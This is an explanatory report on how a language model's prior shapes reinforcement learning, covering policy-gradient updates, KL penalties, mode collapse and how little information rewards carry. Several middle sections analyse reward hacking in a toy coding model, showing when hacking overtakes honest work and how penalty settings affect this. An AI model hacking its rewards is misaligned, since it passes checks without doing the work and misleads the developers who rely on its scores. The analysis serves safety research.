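# What a learner's prior contributes to reinforcement learning before reward shapes it

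## What a learner brings to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is updated so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent and poorly rewarded behaviour less so. Early work applied the method to games and control problems. It is now also a standard late stage in making large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

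Language models are unusual in that they have already trained on trillions of words and word fragments before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a game-playing program can start with random moves. By the time a language model receives its first reward, it can respond in some way to almost any request. People who study and train these systems disagree about how much of the finished model comes from the earlier training and how much comes from the reward.

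### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose a model writes sixteen answers to a maths problem. The answers differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. A checking program compares each final answer with the known solution and awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. An update then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text of the right answers becomes slightly more probable and the text of the wrong ones slightly less. The process repeats with other problems for thousands of steps.

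The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models in much this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using 32 questions per step and sixteen answers per question. It also describes a second reward, equal in weight to the first, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

The model's *policy* is its rule for acting, given as a probability for each possible action or answer. Each of the sixteen answers is a *rollout*, one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. In the maths case, a rollout is a single piece of text. When a model works as an agent, one rollout may include many turns of searching the web, running code and reading the results. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that such tasks can also carry rewards for partial progress.

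The checker's mark is a *verifiable reward*, which is a reward computed by an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Many tasks have no such check. To reward tact or good prose, developers train a *reward model* on people's or AI systems' preferences between answers and use its score as the reward.

The *advantage* of a rollout is its reward minus the policy's average reward on that task. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and four of sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. DeepSeek's method also divides by the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the rewards for that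 problem don't change the policy.

Many recipes include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) Training then maximises reward minus this penalty. Lambert explains that the model starts with many abilities, and that maximising reward alone can move it too far from them. A coefficient sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek used a low coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a fairly recent version of the model rather than the original. Some developers have now dropped the penalty, and Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models whose recipes omit it.

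The model's own policy produces the sixteen answers, and the checker can only sort them.

### The stages before the first reward

A language model starts with random weights, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but *pretraining* changes them long before reinforcement learning begins. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

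*Midtraining* is a shorter stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses selected or synthetic text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it keeps pretraining's next-token objective but shifts the data towards mathematics, code, worked reasoning and long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Writers also disagree about the stage's purpose. Tu and colleagues emphasise strengthening particular skills, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes midtraining as preparation for reinforcement learning rather than a way to add knowledge. According to the guide, it instils habits that reward can later amplify, such as checking one's work, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts. If the guide is right, developers who midtrain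 a model are deliberately shaping the behaviour that reinforcement learning starts from.

In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but usually only on the answers. After this stage the model replies to a question, whereas a base model might only extend it. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards teaches judgment.

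*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of every training stage for an open model with 16 billion weights.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next token of web text, mathematics and code | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Next token of selected science and reasoning text | About 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Next token of long documents, then more mathematics and code | About 214 billion tokens |
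| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | About 2.9 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Automatic checks on whether an answer obeys its instructions | 29,800 prompts |

The last row looks smaller than it is because the model attempted each prompt many times. The 1,400 steps of 512 rollouts come to roughly 700,000 attempts.

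This order is common but not required. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages after pretraining: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally training on human feedback for qualities that no checker can test. Other developers train specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distil them into one model, a pattern Lambert finds in several 2026 recipes.

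In this report, the *starting model* is the model when reinforcement learning begins, after pretraining and any further training on text or demonstrations. The *prior* is everything the learner has before the first reward of the stage under discussion: its starting policy, its representations and the biases of its learning rule. DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning in between, so the prior for the second round included the effects of the first.

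### A learner that starts from random weights

AlphaZero is the standard contrast. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its network began with random weights. For each move, a search ran 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network's own estimates. Each finished game was scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted results closer to the actual ones. Within a day, AlphaZero played all three games at a superhuman level.

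A random start can work in such games because one of two equally bad players can still win, which gives self-play successes to learn from. It works far less well for text. Instella-MoE has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens, and a network that drew evenly from it would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10<sup>51</sup> attempts. Even sixteen trillion samples would almost certainly all be wrong. Pretraining makes right answers likely enough for sampling to find them.

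Even AlphaZero, whose developers call its learning *tabula rasa*, had some prior knowledge built in. Silver and colleagues say they supplied the rules of each game, input and output laid out as a grid like the board, exploration noise scaled to the usual number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games. The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, which suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere and depend on adjacent points. It suits chess less well, since pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Another textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), suggests that the structure of AlphaZero's network perhaps contains some element of general learning, since the same design was used for three games.

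### Where something other than reward gets in

The starting policy is the most visible of these places. It determines which kinds of rollouts the checker gets to score and how often each kind appears. The wording of the prompt belongs here too. DeepSeek used a template that instructed R1-Zero to reason before answering, which encouraged written-out reasoning before any reward arrived.

The policy depends on learned representations, the features that a network computes internally on the way to an output. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits pretraining with supplying both these representations and broad knowledge of the world. Representations differ from the policy in that two models could write the same sixteen answers with the same probabilities and still encode the problem differently. An update based on identical marks could then change their behaviour on other problems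 in different ways, and the training score would not show the difference.

*Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and learning rule to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training signal equally well. The convolutional network's suitability for Go is an example of bias from architecture. Bias can also come from the learning rule. A learner that trains on samples from its own policy tends to end up at a solution near where it began, and Lambert argues that this happens even without a KL penalty.

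The reward model sits outside the learner and is, strictly, part of the reward, but developers usually make it from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single score. The reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* had the same architecture as R1 and was trained on comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek language model. Pretraining can therefore also influence the learner through the reward model. If a model trained on such scores turns out polite, it is correct to credit either the reward or the pretraining behind it. A similar question arises with animals, since part of what they find rewarding is innate. Learned reward models are also prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. DeepSeek therefore did not use them when training on reasoning problems.

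### The question and two answers to it

A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same reward for a sound derivation, a remembered result, a lucky guess and two mistakes that cancel out. The reward defines success, but it does not determine which of several equally successful behaviours training strengthens, and it cannot reinforce a success that never occurs in a rollout. However, the policy changes during training, so behaviours that were absent from early rollouts may appear in later ones, and a method that works nine times in ten will earn more reward than one that works eight times in ten.

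One view is that reward mostly selects and amplifies behavior the starting model already shows occasionally, so the prior determines what the model can become. The other is that, with enough training on suitable tasks, the model will learn whatever behavior is rewarded, and the prior mainly affects how long that takes.

Few people hold either view without conditions. Lambert favours a version of the first, the "elicitation" theory, on which the base model sets most of a final model's potential, but expects it to hold only where the later training is light. On reasoning ability in particular, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, find published work split between those who see reinforcement learning as a refiner of existing ability and those who report gains beyond it. The two answers lead to different expectations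 on these questions:

- Can reward teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces? A common yardstick is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled attempts solves.
- When several behaviours earn the same reward in training, which of them does the model learn, and what will it do *out of distribution*, in situations unlike those seen in training?
- Do motives that earlier stages have set survive a long course of reward?
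- Does a learned reward model pass on the leanings of its own pretraining, so that the prior has a hand even in what looks like the work of reward?

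## How starting probabilities steer each update

Both sides accept the arithmetic of a single update, which is easiest to follow on a task with three possible actions. Actions A and B each earn a reward of 1, and action C earns 0. The starting model picks A with probability 0.10, B with probability 0.05 and C with probability 0.85. A and B could be two sound methods for the same maths problem, and C any failed attempt.

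### One update

The policy in this example has one adjustable number per action, called a *logit*. A *softmax* converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

π<sub>i</sub> = exp(θ<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(θ<sub>j</sub>)

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the logit of action i and π<sub>i</sub> is its probability. Language models also choose each token through a softmax, but a large network computes the logits.

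The average reward is R = Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub>, where r<sub>j</sub> is the reward for action j. A *policy gradient* method changes each logit in proportion to how much a small rise in that logit would raise R. A small rise in θ<sub>i</sub> raises action i's own probability at the rate π<sub>i</sub>(1 − π<sub>i</sub>) and lowers the probability of every other action j at the rate π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub>. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

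∂R/∂θ<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub> − π<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> π<sub>j</sub>r<sub>j</sub> = π<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub> − R)

The term in brackets is the advantage, so each logit moves by the action's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because each action's reward is weighted in R by how often the policy takes that action. An action the policy takes once in a thousand attempts contributes a thousandth of its reward to R, and a small change to its logit hardly changes R.

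In the example R is 0.15, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.85 and C has one of −0.15. The updates are:

- A: 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085
- B: 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425
- C: 0.85 × −0.15 = −0.1275

A's update is twice B's only because A was twice as likely to begin with. Adding the updates, 0.085 for A and 0.0425 for B, to the logits with a step size of one multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.085 − 0.0425), raising it from 2 to about 2.09. The probabilities are now roughly 0.120 for A, 0.057 for B and 0.823 for the third option. The next updates to A and B are 0.099 and 0.047, a wider gap than in the first step.

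### Why the likelier of two good actions pulls ahead

If A starts out more likely than B, the ratio π<sub>A</sub>/π<sub>B</sub> has to keep growing. Its logarithm equals θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>, and each update changes that difference by the step size times (π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>)(1 − R). The factor 1 − R is positive as long as C has any probability, and π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub> is positive as long as A is more likely than B. Each update therefore raises the ratio, which keeps A more likely than B, so the next update raises it again.

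Geodesic, an AI safety research group, gave a version of this proof in July 2026, using a three-action toy model like the one here. It credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They also prove that the probability of every action with less than the highest reward falls towards zero, a result they trace to earlier work. They leave open whether the same happens to the less likely of two equally good actions.

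In the three-action example it does. The three updates always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. When the steps are small, exp(−θ<sub>B</sub>) − exp(−θ<sub>A</sub>) also stays constant, a fact that Barzdukas and colleagues use in their own proof. As C's logit falls without limit, the logits of A and B must together rise without limit. The constant difference puts a ceiling on B's logit, so all of the later rise goes to A. The same two facts fix the split between A and B at every level of success:

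| Chance of earning the reward | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 21.5 |

B earns full reward every time the policy tries it, but when the policy reaches 99% success, B is still rarer than it was at the start. A graph of the success rate would show steady improvement and miss B's decline.

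Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this narrowing to the factor π<sub>i</sub> in the update. They cancel the factor by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs. Outcomes then settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards, which in the example means one half each for A and B. In tests on a small grid world with several equally good end points, ordinary training put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness, while the corrected version covered them all. In the two-dimensional grid, the corrected version's distance from the target distribution was about a ninth of the ordinary method's. This is good evidence that π<sub>i</sub> causes the narrowing in a setting this simple. But the correction can raise an outcome's reward only after that outcome appears in the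 sample, so it preserves existing variety without adding more.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The growing lead comes from the path that training takes, since the objective does not favour A over B. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that always succeeds has the same average reward of 1, whether it repeats one right answer or uses them all. The starting point and the update rule therefore determine which of these policies training approaches.

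A KL penalty removes the tie. Training then maximises R − β·KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>), where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy, β is the penalty's coefficient, and KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>) is the sum over actions of π<sub>i</sub> log(π<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>0,i</sub>). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a compact derivation of the best policy under this objective. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

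r<sub>i</sub> − β(log(π<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>0,i</sub>) + 1) + λ = 0

The constant λ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for π<sub>i</sub> gives the optimum

π<sup>∗</sup><sub>i</sub> = π<sub>0,i</sub> · exp(r<sub>i</sub>/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total come to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior in the statistician's sense, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence that the reward supplies, and the trained policy is the posterior. A small β makes the evidence strong.

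With β = 0.25, a reward of 1 multiplies an action's starting probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, before the division by Z. The probabilities in the example end near 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and A is still exactly twice as likely as B. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that when two answers earn the same reward, this ratio doesn't depend on β, so a weaker penalty doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the more common one. They propose giving extra reward to good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the example, B would need a reward of about 1.17 to end up as likely as A.

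An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, by contrast gives an optimum that does not depend on the starting policy. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give this optimum as proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 0.25, both A and B would end near 0.495 from any start. Whether the prior affects the optimum therefore depends partly on which regulariser a developer picks.

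The optimum also doesn't determine the path training takes. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the start, so the first update is the same with or without the penalty, and the ratio of A to B still goes from 2 to 2.09. The penalty pulls the policy back only once it has moved away. A run that stops early can therefore end some way from the 2:1 split.

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on success, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer. In the example, that is two thirds A and one third B. Dymetman doubts that real training reaches this distribution, because a network can represent only some distributions and this one may not be among them. Dymetman illustrates this with five answers, three of them correct, and two imperfect candidates. The first is right 93% of the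 time and nearly matches the starting model's mix of correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second is better under the KL-penalised objective once β falls below about 0.064, because its extra five points of accuracy then outweigh its greater distance from the starting model. A very weak penalty can therefore lead to the same narrowing as no penalty.

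A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model helps when that model is already good, but it can greatly limit performance when most of the learning is still to be done. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3 with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, using a small language model with half a billion weights. On one task, PantryPlan, the starting model already gave varied solutions, scoring 0.91 on the study's diversity measure. With the strongest penalty, the model kept that variety (0.93) and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than with rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, the model solved 20.7% within eight attempts with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with rehearsal.

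Lambert describes a similar trade-off in TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

### When the better-paid action starts out rare

Two actions seldom earn exactly the same reward, and when they differ, the reward can favor one action while the starting probabilities favor the other. Geodesic's example is a model that can either do a coding task honestly or hack the reward. Honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, and the hack always works, for a reward of 1.0. Suppose the model starts with probability 0.05 on honest work, 0.01 on hacking and 0.94 on failing, so the average reward is 0.05. Each action's update is its probability times the difference between its reward and that average. Honest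 work therefore gets a larger update (0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375) than hacking (0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095), even though its reward is lower.

Honest work's early lead doesn't last. Once the policy works honestly almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work has almost no advantage, while hacking still has one of about 0.2. Hacking gains slowly while it is rare and faster as it becomes common. In Geodesic's exact-gradient simulations, policies that start with little hacking learn honest work first, then learn to hack if training continues. With no penalty, this model always reaches the highest reward eventually.

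The number of training steps before hacking takes over is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. If a policy no longer fails at all and hacks one time in a hundred, hacking reaches a probability of one half after about 270 steps of size one. From one time in a thousand it takes about 2,500 steps, and from one in ten thousand about 25,000. A developer who knows how long training will run could in principle use this relationship, although a step in this model doesn't correspond to any fixed number of steps in a real run.

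Mei and colleagues show how much a small change in the starting policy can matter. They gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and compared two starting policies. One had probability 0.05 on the best action and 0.01 on the second best, and the other had these two swapped. The first was close to optimal after 100 steps. The second moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to escape, and for part of that time the best action became less likely. They prove that training with the exact gradient always escapes eventually. This counts against one claim by Sinha and colleagues, who argue that an outcome with the largest update moves irreversibly towards certainty. The growing lead is permanent only between actions with equal rewards, because an action with a higher reward eventually overtakes the leader.

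A KL penalty changes this conclusion because its optimum still depends on the starting odds. The odds of hacking against honest work end at their starting value times exp(0.2/β), so hacking becomes more likely than honest work only if its starting odds exceed exp(−0.2/β). That threshold is about 0.135 at β = 0.1 and 0.018 at β = 0.05, the value Lambert reports for open-instruct, an open codebase for training language models. At either setting, a model that starts with one hack for every hundred honest attempts still works honestly more often than it hacks, however long it trains. At β = 0.001, the coefficient in DeepSeek's recipe, the threshold would be around 10<sup>−87</sup>, too low for the penalty to prevent hacking from becoming more likely in practice.

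DeepSeek regularly replaces the reference model, which weakens the protection against hacking at any β. If each period of training reached its optimum, the posterior from one period would become the prior for the next, and the same evidence would count again. At β = 0.1, odds of hacking that started at 1 to 1,000 would rise to about 1 to 135 after one period, and hacking would be the more likely action after four.

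### What sixteen attempts can miss

This arithmetic uses exact averages over everything the policy might do, but real training estimates them from a small group of sampled attempts. The share of attempts that took an action replaces its probability, and the group's average reward replaces R. An action missing from the group has a share of zero, so its logit doesn't move.

A behaviour with probability p turns up at least once in sixteen attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>16</sup>. For p = 0.05 that is about 56%, and for p = 0.001 about 1.6%. Larger batches raise the chance of seeing a behaviour if it is possible on many questions. With 32 questions and sixteen attempts at each, as in DeepSeek's recipe, a behaviour with probability 0.001 has a 40% chance of appearing in a given step.

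DeepSeek's division by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, its advantage is 0.94 before the division and 3.87 after. The division scales every update on that question by the same amount, so it speeds up learning without changing the balance between A and B.

Sampling can also keep training from reaching the optimum. At β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies a starting probability by exp(20), or about 485 million, before normalisation. The KL-penalised optimum would raise a unique right answer from one chance in a hundred million to a probability of about 0.83. But a training run of a million sampled attempts has only about a 1% chance of producing that answer even once. Anyone who argues that reward can teach almost anything because the optimum allows it must also explain how the behaviour first gets into a sample.

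Luck also matters for more common behaviours. Suppose A and B both start with probability 0.05. About half of all first groups of sixteen will contain exactly one of them. If a group has two attempts with A, none with B and fourteen failures, A's logit rises by 0.109 times the step size and B's stays the same. A then becomes 1.12 times as likely as B with a step size of one, and three times as likely with a step size of ten. After that, the update favours A on average, by the same proof as before.

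Geodesic simulated many runs from a balanced start and found that they ended with very different mixtures of the two good actions. Smaller groups and larger steps widened the spread. The hacking example was less safe under sampling than under exact averages. Some sampled runs hacked early by chance and then learned to hack, even from starting points where the exact update would have reached honest work within the length of the run. A developer who measures a low starting rate of hacking therefore can't be certain of a good outcome, and two runs from the same model can differ.

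More training can undo bad luck if one action is strictly the best. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that sampled updates still close the gap to the best reward, at a rate proportional to one over the number of steps, if the step size is small enough. A bad start can make the constant in that rate very large. On some problems the delay is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the best action, as in the hacking example. The result assumes a single best action. If two actions are equally good, the reward does not restore the balance between them after an unlucky start.

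### Where three actions stop being a guide

Whether the lead grows depends on how the policy stores its probabilities and which update it uses. Barzdukas and colleagues show this with the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities. Each logit then changes in proportion to the reward alone, without the factor π<sub>i</sub>, so A and B keep their ratio of 2 and finish at two thirds and one third. A hack that starts at a probability of one in a thousand, with honest work making up the rest, would reach one half after about 35 units of training, compared with 2,500 under the ordinary gradient. The optimisers that developers use for language models don't exactly match either method, so the toy model gives better grounds for expecting the likelier behaviour to have an advantage than for predicting how large that advantage will be.

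Training on many tasks makes exact ties less common. If a model carries a preference for one method from question to question, the method's average reward across all the questions is what matters. If methods A and B both solve one problem but B solves more of the others, B has the higher average reward and should overtake A, provided training runs long enough and samples B often enough. Geodesic lists training on several tasks and larger numbers of actions among the extensions still to be worked out.

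A language model also has no separate logit for each complete answer. All of its answers come from the same weights, so an update that makes one answer likelier changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) estimates the effect of one rollout on another as the learning rate times the first rollout's advantage times a coupling term, which measures how similarly the two rollouts' log-probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If the coupling is positive, a reward for one rollout also raises the other's probability, even if the other has never been sampled, which is an exception to the rule that an unsampled behaviour gets no update.

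The exception's reach depends on which rollouts are coupled. Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for a set of maths problems. Coupling was clearly positive between solutions that used the same method, and weak or negative between those that used different methods. Rewarding one algebraic solution would therefore make other algebraic solutions more likely but do little for a geometric one. If this holds more widely, methods compete in a language model much as A and B do in the toy model, except that each "action" is a family of answers.

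The same researchers observed sudden drops in accuracy late in training, in two model families and under five training recipes, two of which penalised distance from the reference model. They argue that training concentrates on one method until the model has too few left to sustain its accuracy. They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent concentration when the reward gap between the best method and the next is large relative to β. This follows from the exponential in the KL-penalised optimum. With β = 0.04, the optimum multiplies the starting odds of a method that works 90% of the time over one that works 80% of the time by 12. Their explanation of the accuracy drops rests on stronger assumptions about learning rates and answer lengths, so it is less secure than the observation.

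A poor starting policy can slow learning far more in tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the policy has to learn the right action in some states before the right action in others begins to earn reward. Until then, the right action's logit in those other states keeps falling and stays the lowest of the three actions' logits. The delays compound along the chain, and the total delay can grow exponentially. The example is a deliberate worst case, and an agent that already takes sensible actions at most steps would start from a much better position.

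## The case that the prior decides

People who think the prior decides accept that reward can greatly change a model's behaviour. But they hold that nearly all the content of that change comes from the learner, including the skills it uses and its reasons for acting.

### At most one bit per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail check answers one such question per rollout, whether the rollout is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

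H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.08 when p is 0.01, because an expected failure is hardly news.

Pretraining gives a model feedback at every token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits once pretraining is well under way. In reinforcement learning, a long reasoning rollout runs past 10,000 tokens and provides at most one bit of feedback, and Ord guesses that the hardest agent tasks take a million tokens. By these estimates, reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training as pretraining does.

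In a small public run in August 2026, Julian Minder trained *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*, a language model with 973 million weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Each of the 467 steps used 16 questions with 16 attempts at each, and a correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The rewards from all 119,552 attempts carried at most one bit each, or about 15 kilobytes in total. Minder had pretrained the model on 7.35 billion tokens, which at 3 bits per token is 22 billion bits, over 180,000 times as much. The rewards actually carried less than their maximum, because the model's GSM8K score rose from 1.74% to 16.83%, and success rates in that range yield 0.13 to 0.65 bits per attempt, or roughly 2 to 10 kilobytes in all.

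That is a few pages of plain text, far too little to teach a network English or what a word problem is. Minder's supervised fine-tuning had already included the GSM8K training problems four times. The reward didn't teach the model to add, either. When Minder asked it for 23 plus 58, it answered 58. It improved at word problems in the format it had trained on, while its scores on four other tests fell by one to three percentage points. Minder ran the reinforcement learning only once on this model, so the drops could be due to chance.

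Engineers already rely on this estimate. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training tools, recommends small adapters for reinforcement learning because each episode yields only about one bit. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the model's own weights fixed.)

A version of the argument on AI forums converts the count of marks into a share of compute. If reinforcement learning yields one mark per thousand tokens and pretraining yields one per token, the two stages deliver equal numbers of marks only when reinforcement learning processes a thousand times as many tokens, or 99.9% of the total. By this estimate, pretraining still mostly shapes a model when half of all compute goes to reinforcement learning. Even the argument's proponent thinks 99.9% is too high. A policy gradient applies the one mark to every token of the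 rollout, and counting marks gives all feedback equal weight.

### How a few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. If only the number of bits in the training signal mattered, we would expect pretraining to improve the model faster.

One explanation is that pretraining and reinforcement learning provide different kinds of information. Most of what a model learns from a page of text, such as which synonym the writer chose or how the writer laid out a list, has no bearing on whether it can solve a given problem, whereas every bit from a checker is about success. In pretraining, the training signal for right answers competes with much larger signals for predicting everything else, and reinforcement learning removes that competition. This would also explain why a policy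 gradient tends to beat repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, since fine-tuning again trains the model to predict every token, including the many that made no difference to the result.

The explanation is speculative, but Minder's run fits it. Four passes through the problems by imitation left the model at 1.74%, and one pass with reward then raised it to 16.83%. Minder does not report a fifth pass of imitation, which would have been a fairer comparison.

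Under this account of why reward works so fast, the outcome still depends mainly on the prior. A few well-aimed bits are enough when the rewarded policy is only a few bits away from the starting model. A network drawing evenly from Instella-MoE's vocabulary would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10<sup>51</sup> attempts. If pretraining raises that answer's probability to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, the first change is worth about 160 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the increase) and the second about 10. By this measure, the prior accounts for 94% of the total, although a user would mainly notice the last ten bits. A game-playing program that starts from random weights has to get all of its bits from play, which helps explain why such programs need so many games.

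*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. It compared two versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, 5 billion tokens into midtraining. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The difference between the two versions' gains must therefore come from the learner.

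Mao and colleagues suggest that random marks can help because the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which some random updates happen to strengthen. They also trained a model on meaningless strings of tokens in place of questions. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

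The best runs are less impressive than they look. In one, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but it was the best of sixteen, and picking it out requires knowing the right answers. That choice supplies up to four bits of information that did not come from the rewards.

It also illustrates the main objection to the whole argument. A limit on the number of bits limits how finely reward can specify a policy, but not how different the chosen policy will be. A single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one, and twenty bits can pick out one policy in a million. If pretraining has left a model able to act as either an honest or a dishonest assistant, very little information may determine which one it acts as.

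Small changes can also compound. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which is effectively never. Raising each step to 95% takes about 3 bits per step, and the model then completes the task 36% of the time. Reward on the full task could not start this improvement, since no rollout would succeed, but reward on shorter pieces could.

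The one-bit ceiling depends on the method. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes research agents whose runs last 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed logs of tool calls and errors, which training reduces to one number. A method that used the logs would not be limited to one bit. Ord makes a similar exception for partial credit, and warns that the bits available are an upper bound on what a model learns in either stage.

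The information argument therefore strongly supports the claim that the prior determines what a learner knows, but only weakly supports the claim that it determines the learner's dispositions. Fifteen kilobytes is too little to encode a language, but easily enough to encode an instruction to use existing knowledge for a different purpose.

### What reward strengthens

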